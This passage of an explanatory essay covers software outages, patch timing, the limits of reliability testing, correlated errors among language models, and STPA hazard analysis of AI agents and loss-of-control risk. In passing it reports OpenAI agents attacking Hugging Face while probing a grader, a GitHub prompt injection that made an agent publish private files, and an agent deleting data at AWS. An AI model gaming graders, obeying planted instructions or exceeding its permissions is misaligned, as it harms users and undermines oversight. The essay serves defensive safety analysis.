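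The timing was weaker evidence than it seemed, because once two major systems have failed, journalists pay more attention to the next failure, even if it is small. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) includes a 30-minute outage at United Airlines that affected fewer than 150 flights. In another week, few people outside the airline might have heard of it.

Motive is a less reliable guide to whether a failure was an attack or an accident when the attacker may be an AI agent. Chris Krebs, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, thought a partial failure of the NSA's network looked more like a patch that had gone wrong, because Chinese hackers inside the network would either destroy it or stay hidden. That reasoning is sensible for spies, but the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to understand a grader and fitted neither description.

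The official explanations also changed. Microsoft first mentioned a problem during a network upgrade and later described the July bug. The FAA spent the first days looking for defective equipment, but Duffy said the equipment was not defective. The theory that patches for AI-found flaws explained all of the week's failures was too broad, and Warner himself excluded the FAA's outage from it.

A wrong guess about the cause of an outage can prolong it, because the first steps depend on the suspected cause. Engineers who suspect an intruder may cut connections and preserve evidence, while those who suspect an update try to reverse it. At Knight Capital, reversing the wrong update increased the losses. In the first hours, it is often safer to describe what has failed than to name a cause.

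### How long to test a patch

Installing a security patch immediately may break something, but testing it first gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw. Publishing the patch makes waiting riskier, because attackers can study it to find the flaw.

A simple model shows how the best choice depends on the attackers. Let a be the expected loss for each day the hole stays open, and b the expected loss from installing the patch without any tests. If every day of testing halves the chance that a faulty patch gets through, the expected cost of testing for T days is

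aT + b/2ᵀ

Suppose that an attack and a failed patch would each cost $10 million, and that an untested patch fails 10 per cent of the time, so b is $1 million. The last two columns show the expected cost for two levels of threat:

| Days of testing | Chance that the patch fails | Cost if the daily chance of attack is 1% | Cost if the daily chance of attack is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | $1.00 million | $1.00 million |
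| 1 | 5% | $0.60 million | $0.90 million |
| 2 | 2.5% | $0.45 million | $1.05 million |
| 3 | 1.25% | $0.43 million | $1.33 million |
| 4 | 0.6% | $0.46 million | $1.66 million |

With the weaker threat, the owners should test for three days. If attackers with AI tools become four times as likely to strike, the owners should test for only one day, which raises the chance of a failed patch from 1.25 to 5 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show that accidents from patches can become more common even when everyone decides sensibly.

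The number of patches has risen too. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Stanciuc. If each fix had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something at a company, the chance of at least one failure would be 16 per cent with 170 fixes and 75 per cent with 1,400. Forlini reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

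In *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026), Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says that emergency patches go into core infrastructure within hours, often without the full test cycle. They also tend to change components that everything else depends on.

Companies could test more patches properly if they knew which ones could wait. Vicens and Anand quote a researcher who counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363 (about 1.4 per cent). But some attacks go undetected, and attackers may have missed some of the other vulnerabilities only because people patched them quickly.

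Waiting longer does not always help either. Microsoft's July bug survived more than three months of real use, so a few more days in the same laboratory would probably not have found it. A test on newer machines with realistic traffic might have. Microsoft also has reason to want faster patching. The Korea Times' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* describes a memo from the month of the outage, whose author complained that an urgent fix had taken five to six days to reach all of Microsoft's servers. For the most urgent security problems, the memo's author wanted to get from detection to safe worldwide deployment in an hour.

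### A backlog or a permanent race

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that the wave of patches should follow a bell curve, because old software has a large backlog of flaws and the work should slow down once people have repaired the worst of them. He compared the outages to closing a bridge to mend a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, Warner similarly predicts a period of outages, after which systems will be safer.

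Others think the problem lies in how organisations make changes and will last unless they alter that process. Jeff Collins, who runs the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that AI finds vulnerabilities at machine speed while testing and deployment safeguards remain "stuck at human speed". Another executive, Amit Shah, pointed out that an AI tool may find a flaw in seconds without knowing what else its repair will break, and that the person who approves the patch sees only a recommendation. Rob Joyce, a former senior NSA official, had warned in September 2025 that patching lagged behind discovery. According to SC Media's *AI identifying weakness is only part of challenge*, he was especially worried about old systems that are no longer supported and organisations without the staff to install patches.

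The two views partly concern different quantities. Suppose a program contains 5,000 flaws, and each month AI tools find 10 per cent of the remaining ones for repair while programmers add 20 new ones. The first month brings 500 repairs. As the backlog shrinks towards 200, repairs fall towards 20 a month, matching the number of new flaws. Steinhauer is right that a backlog can pass, but the number of later repairs depends on the quality of new code. Repairs are also new code, and Microsoft's fix in July introduced the bug that brought down its gateway.

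A more capable model could also find flaws that earlier ones missed, which would create a new backlog. Mother Jones reports little sign that discovery is slowing. The security company Qualys counted more than 1,200 Microsoft fixes in November, fewer than the 1,400 reported for October, but the figures come from different sources and one month's drop is not enough to identify a peak.

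## What prevents accidents, and which measures also stop misuse

Engineers mostly rely on testing to judge how many bugs remain in a system, since faster repairs do not show this. Testing can demonstrate moderate reliability, but not the extreme reliability that some dangerous systems need. Further protection has to come from how people design a system, what they allow it to do and how they respond when it fails. Some of these measures also stop attackers, but others work only when nobody is trying to defeat them.

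### How much testing can show

Suppose a program runs for n hours without failing. If it fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability of such a run is

e^(−λn)

If a program's failure rate is 3/n, the chance that it completes a test of length n without failing is about 5 per cent, and at higher rates the chance is smaller. Engineers who see no failures in such a test can therefore treat 3/n as an upper bound on the true rate with 95 per cent confidence. Even a perfect program needs a test this long to establish that bound, because the bound depends only on n.

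| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one copy | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The last row is a real target for civil airliners. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although that limit excludes software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the limit is not absurdly strict.

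Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy of the software would take 1.14 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years.

Fixing bugs during the test does not get round the problem. Butler and Finelli used data on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08 per cent after its sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the table is a coincidence.)

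Littlewood and Strigini explain why testing improves reliability more slowly over time. The bugs that cause the most failures usually appear first, so testers fix them first, and the remaining bugs rarely cause failures. In one command and control system, running the program nearly 12 times as long increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A single user could ignore such a fault, but it would cause about 200 errors a year in a program running on a million machines.

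The bound also holds only if future use resembles the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that test cases must be statistically representative of real use, and that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another. Testers must also recognise wrong answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking answers often takes longer than running the program. After every update, testing has to start again, because a repair can introduce a worse bug than the one it removes. Developers who change a chatbot's prompt, router or weights every few weeks never collect much evidence of this kind about any one version.

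An attacker breaks the assumption that test inputs resemble those in real use by looking for what the testers did not try. Developers should hire experts to attack the system first, but a month of failed attacks does not put a bound like 3/n on the failure rate, because nobody knows how the next attacker's ideas will differ from the experts'.

### When safeguards fail together

If one safeguard isn't reliable enough, the natural response is to add another. Suppose that two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that 10 per cent of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail becomes

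0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001

or about once in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse. Nearly all of this comes from the first term, the shared cause. Engineers who eliminated every other failure would improve the result by less than 1 per cent, and a third safeguard with the same weakness would not help either.

Ariane 5's backup was the extreme case, since it ran the same program as the main unit. An obvious remedy is to have separate teams write separate programs, and John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of it in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile.

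Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random cases. Six never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. But the programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, with as many as eight failing on a single case. Students working on one task may not be typical of professional programmers, but the experiment refutes the claim that writing programs separately guarantees independent failures.

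One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had put this into a formula in 1985. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on a particular input. Two teams that work separately both fail on it with probability θ². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs never cause trouble and the other 1 per cent each cause one program in ten to fail. A single program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs fail together on one in 10,000. That is the same rate as when 10 per cent of failures have a shared cause, even though neither team copied the other.

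Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers cannot simply assume that separate versions of a program fail independently, and that no experiment could confirm it at the failure rates aircraft need. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini still see clear evidence that using separate versions can be expected to improve reliability over a single version, though researchers disagree about how much.

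AI developers face the same question when they have one model check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared a larger proportion of their errors, even when the models came from different companies. A model marking other models' answers tended to overrate those weaker than itself, because it accepted mistakes it would also have made.

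Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the official answers, because two models that both answer correctly will count as sharing an error if the official answer is wrong. This is less likely to explain the results for forecasts, which are checked against actual events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, reports an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found between people.

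Averaging several forecasts is supposed to cancel out such errors. With three equally good forecasters whose errors have correlation r, the average has

(1 + 2r)/3

of the error variance of one forecaster. For independent forecasters this is a third. With a correlation of 0.77 it is 85 per cent, so the second and third models add little.

Taking a vote among models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For comparison, if 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

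None of these experiments tested safety monitors, and a second model will still catch some of the first one's mistakes. But a safeguard that works differently should share fewer weaknesses with the first model. Two language models may both misread an ambiguous instruction, while a program that blocks all outgoing email does not need to interpret it. This matters even more against an attacker, who can keep trying until one input gets past both models.

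### STPA on an agent that deletes files

Engineers can only add a safeguard against a danger they have thought of. STPA, the method of hazard analysis that goes with Leveson's control theory of accidents (STAMP), is a systematic way to look for the others. Its four steps are easiest to follow on a small example, such as an agent that tidies a company's shared drive and may delete files:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to them. The loss here is a record that the company needs and cannot recover. The hazard is that the agent is able to delete the only copy of a file.
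2. Draw the control structure. An employee gives the agent instructions, and the agent sends delete commands to the file system. In return, the file system gives the agent a list of files and the date on which somebody last opened each one.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. The agent might fail to delete customer data that the law requires the company to erase. It might delete a file that somebody needs, delete an old version before the backup has copied the new one, or keep deleting after the employee has told it to stop.
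4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The agent might delete a needed file because it misread its instructions, but its information might also be misleading. Suppose the date changes only when a person opens a file, and a tax program reads one particular file every April. That file will look abandoned, and an agent that correctly deletes unused files will delete it.

No part is faulty in the last scenario, so testing the agent and the file system separately would not reveal the problem. The analysts could respond by requiring the file system to keep deleted files for 30 days and notify their owners.

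Notifying people of a pending automatic change matters as much as delaying it, as a 2021 outage at Google showed. An automatic program there reduces the computing capacity reserved for internal services that seem to use too little of it. The usage figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it planned a large cut. The cut was delayed for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but nobody was notified, and it caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had paid more attention to how the program made its decisions than to the figures it relied on.

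Google has since analysed some of its most complex systems with STPA. It says each analysis took engineer-weeks of work and that together they found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before any caused an outage. It does not say how many would have happened. Google adopted the method partly because its error budgets, which allow a service a certain amount of failure, make no sense for losses that must never occur, such as a privacy breach. The method also takes practice, and a two-day workshop was too short for most engineers to learn to draw a useful control structure, according to *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*.

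### What STPA has found in frontier AI

Researchers have begun to apply the method to the most advanced AI systems. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts for analysts to examine each part of a control loop that contains AI, and applies them to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. This version of the method covers only simple arrangements so far, leaving out groups of agents and systems that improve themselves, and it does not address alignment.

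Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a typical AI company whose programmers use an agent to change the company's own code. They built their picture of the company from public documents, and combined STPA with two related methods. One (STECA) looks for gaps in a written plan, and the other (FRAM) examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can add up to a danger. They found several weaknesses that a test of the model alone would not reveal:

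- A command to stop the agent can come too late. The companies they looked at review their agents' work after a session ends, so a harmful change may already be in use when the alarm reaches somebody who can act on it.
- Some important controls have no named owner in the published documents, including the authority to pause a system. The documents name somebody who may widen a system's use before an audit, but nobody who may narrow it.
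- Safeguards can weaken together. The same policies govern the programmers, the agent's restrictions, the review of its code and the threshold for alarms. If pressure to work faster loosens these policies, all four weaken at once.
- Human review is less independent than it looks. The reviewer reads the agent's explanation along with its code, and may end up checking whether the code fits the explanation instead of whether it is safe.

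The third finding is a common-cause failure that develops slowly. A company could multiply the failure rates of four safeguards as if they were independent, without noticing that the same managers had relaxed them all.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that capability tests miss such problems because they cover only the model, and that older methods such as fault trees miss them because they are designed to find failed parts. This is persuasive, but they did not try those methods on the same company for comparison. They also lacked operational data, so they could identify possible weaknesses but not say which ones exist. A month later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while the company's monitoring software was not running on the tests. STPA is designed to find this kind of gap, but the incident doesn't prove that an analysis would have found it in time.

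The method's results also depend on who uses it. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also warn that using a language model to suggest scenarios may have skewed their results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) therefore applies STPA to AI-assisted safety tools themselves. The hazards it lists include a safety report released with unresolved errors and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. Kroll and colleagues warn more generally that organisations can carry out risk management as an end in itself. For example, a company could complete an STPA analysis and change nothing as a result.

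### Rules enforced outside the model

A hazard analysis produces requirements, and something then has to enforce them. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows how enforcement could work for an agent that manages a calendar. In the paper's example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that overlaps with a meeting he has with a colleague. The agent offers to move the meeting and the user agrees, but the agent's email to the colleague reveals the appointment, even though every tool worked and no attacker was involved.

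Doshi and colleagues use an adapted form of STPA to derive rules that software outside the model would check before every tool call. One rule blocks any email that contains information private to someone other than the recipient. Another requires the agent to notify every participant after it changes an event. If the software can't tell whether a detail is private, it asks the user.

They then described a simplified version in Alloy, a language for formal models of software. Alloy's analyser checks every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found a way for private information to leak. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

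The same rule also works against an attacker. Doshi and colleagues mention a case on GitHub in which planted instructions made an agent read private files and publish them. A ban on moving private data to a public place would stop this, whether the agent had made a mistake or somebody had tricked it. But the data must be labelled correctly, and an outside supplier's labels may be false. So far Doshi and colleagues have analysed only a model of the system, and the software to enforce such rules on a working agent is still only planned.

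Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can cover every input the specification allows, which testing usually cannot, and an attacker cannot find an input that violates the specification unless the proof rests on a false assumption. Formal verification prevents component failures such as Ariane 5's unprotected number conversion if the specification includes the actual flight conditions. It would probably not have saved the Mars Polar Lander, whose software met its own requirements.

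Verification also takes a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that the proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Nobody can write a complete specification of a helpful answer, so it is much easier to verify the small programs that restrict an AI model than the model itself.

Minimal permissions, which give an agent access only to what its task requires, take less work and would probably have prevented Kiro's deletion at AWS. They are less convenient, since an agent that lacks a permission has to stop and ask. If it asks too often, people approve its requests without reading them, which Doshi and colleagues consider a serious weakness of human confirmation. Two permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The agent in the GitHub case could have done little damage if it had been able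 to read private files or publish public ones, but not both.

Restricting permissions protects against people who hijack someone else's agent, but not against a criminal who runs his own agent, because he will give it every permission it needs.

### Staged release and automatic stops

Releasing a change to a few users first can limit the damage from bugs that developers have missed. Suppose an update makes one request in 10,000 fail, on a service with 100 million requests a day. If everyone gets the update at once, there will be about 10,000 failures on the first day. If it goes to 1 per cent of the traffic, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one request will fail within 43 minutes, after about 30,000 requests. By then, about three requests will have failed on average.

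A staged release limits damage only if the bug shows up early and somebody notices the failures. It would have greatly reduced the damage from CrowdStrike's faulty file, which crashed machines almost immediately, but would have done little about Microsoft's gateway bug, which stayed hidden for months. Staging also delays the full release, which matters most for urgent security patches.

Staged release is less effective against misuse than against accidents. Developers who give a new model to trusted partners first can learn much about its bugs, but those partners seldom use it as criminals would. The delay still gives defenders time to fix weaknesses that the model could help attackers find.

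Automatic stops limit damage by cutting off a system that behaves abnormally, but they have to act fast. Knight Capital lost some $10 million a minute for about 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, a stop after half an hour would have prevented only about a third of the loss. A working account limit could have acted within seconds.

A threshold that triggers a stop will also produce false alarms. If each of 1,000 agents triggers one every 1,000 hours, staff will see one an hour on average and be tempted to raise the threshold. A stop is also safe only if the system can do without the part that is stopped, and Ariane 5 could not do without its guidance units. An attacker can stay just below the threshold, or set off the stop to cause an outage.

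### Investigation, reporting and liability

All these measures depend on people learning from earlier failures, and companies have reasons not to disclose them. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents with or without the companies' consent, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses and manufacturers therefore have less reason to fear giving an honest account.

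The United States set up a comparable body for computer security in 2022, the Cyber Safety Review Board, but it could not compel anyone to give evidence. The government dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. Newsweek noted on 1 December 2026 that the board had had no members since. When several large systems failed in November 2026, no standing board existed to examine the failures together, and the public had to rely mostly on explanations from the organisations responsible. OpenAI did invite outsiders to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, but a company that invites investigators can also set the terms of their investigation.

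Once the EU AI Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These duties cover both accidents and misuse because the definition of a serious incident depends on the harm, not on intention.

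The definition leaves out near misses. A company that caught a reversed reward in the laboratory, as OpenAI did in 2019, would not have to report it. In aviation, by contrast, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and the FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations. No comparable system covers AI companies.

Carlucci and colleagues want regulators to collect information even when nothing has gone wrong, such as the time between an alarm and a response, and the number and age of exceptions to an agent's restrictions. Regulators could use these figures to spot safeguards that are weakening together. The figures could also help an attacker, so Carlucci and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the full data only to an auditor.

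Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers an injury or certain other losses from a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it as part of a business.

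Under the directive, a manufacturer also remains fully liable to the victim when a hacker exploits a defect in its product. This gives companies a reason to close security holes as well as fix ordinary bugs. The directive does not make them pay for every misuse, because a tool that works properly may have no defect even when a scammer uses it.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and it does not cover purely financial losses. It would not have compensated Knight Capital, or a company that lost sales because its email was down. Liability can also discourage honesty, since an internal report about a near miss may later become evidence in court. The American rule that keeps NTSB reports out of liability lawsuits helps reduce this conflict by letting investigators publish their findings while victims prove their case separately.

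### Which measures work against both

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind argue that defences against attackers should also stop mistakes. That is true of defences that limit what a system can do, because a blocked connection can't be used either deliberately or by accident. It is less true of defences that look for bad intent. A filter that refuses suspicious requests will not stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder while working for an honest employee.

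Measures that prevent accidents stop only some misuse, because those that depend on failures being rare and random give little protection against an attacker. The right-hand column of the table below applies mainly to attacks that exploit a bug or take over someone else's system.

| Measure | Against accidents | Against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tests with typical inputs | Yes, unless the failure is very rare | Hardly, because attackers choose untypical inputs |
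| Tests by hired attackers | Partly, because some of the bugs they find could also strike by chance | Yes, but without a measure of what they missed |
| Several safeguards of the same kind | Partly, because they share weaknesses | Hardly, because one trick may defeat them all |
| Safeguards of different kinds | Yes | Yes, because an attacker has to defeat each one |
| STPA | Yes, if the company acts on the results | Partly, if the analysts also consider deliberate attacks |
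| Formal verification | Yes, if the specification is right | Yes, for attacks that the specification covers |
| Minimal permissions and isolation | Yes | Yes against hijackers, but not against the system's own operator |
| Staged release | Yes, if the bug shows up early | Partly, because it gives defenders time |
| Automatic stops | Yes, if stopping is safe | Partly, because attackers can avoid or abuse them |
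| Independent investigation and incident reporting | Yes | Yes, if the details do not help other attackers |
| Product liability | Yes, for harm to individuals | Partly, because it rewards companies that close security holes |
| Refusals and account bans | Hardly | Yes, if the user's intent is apparent |
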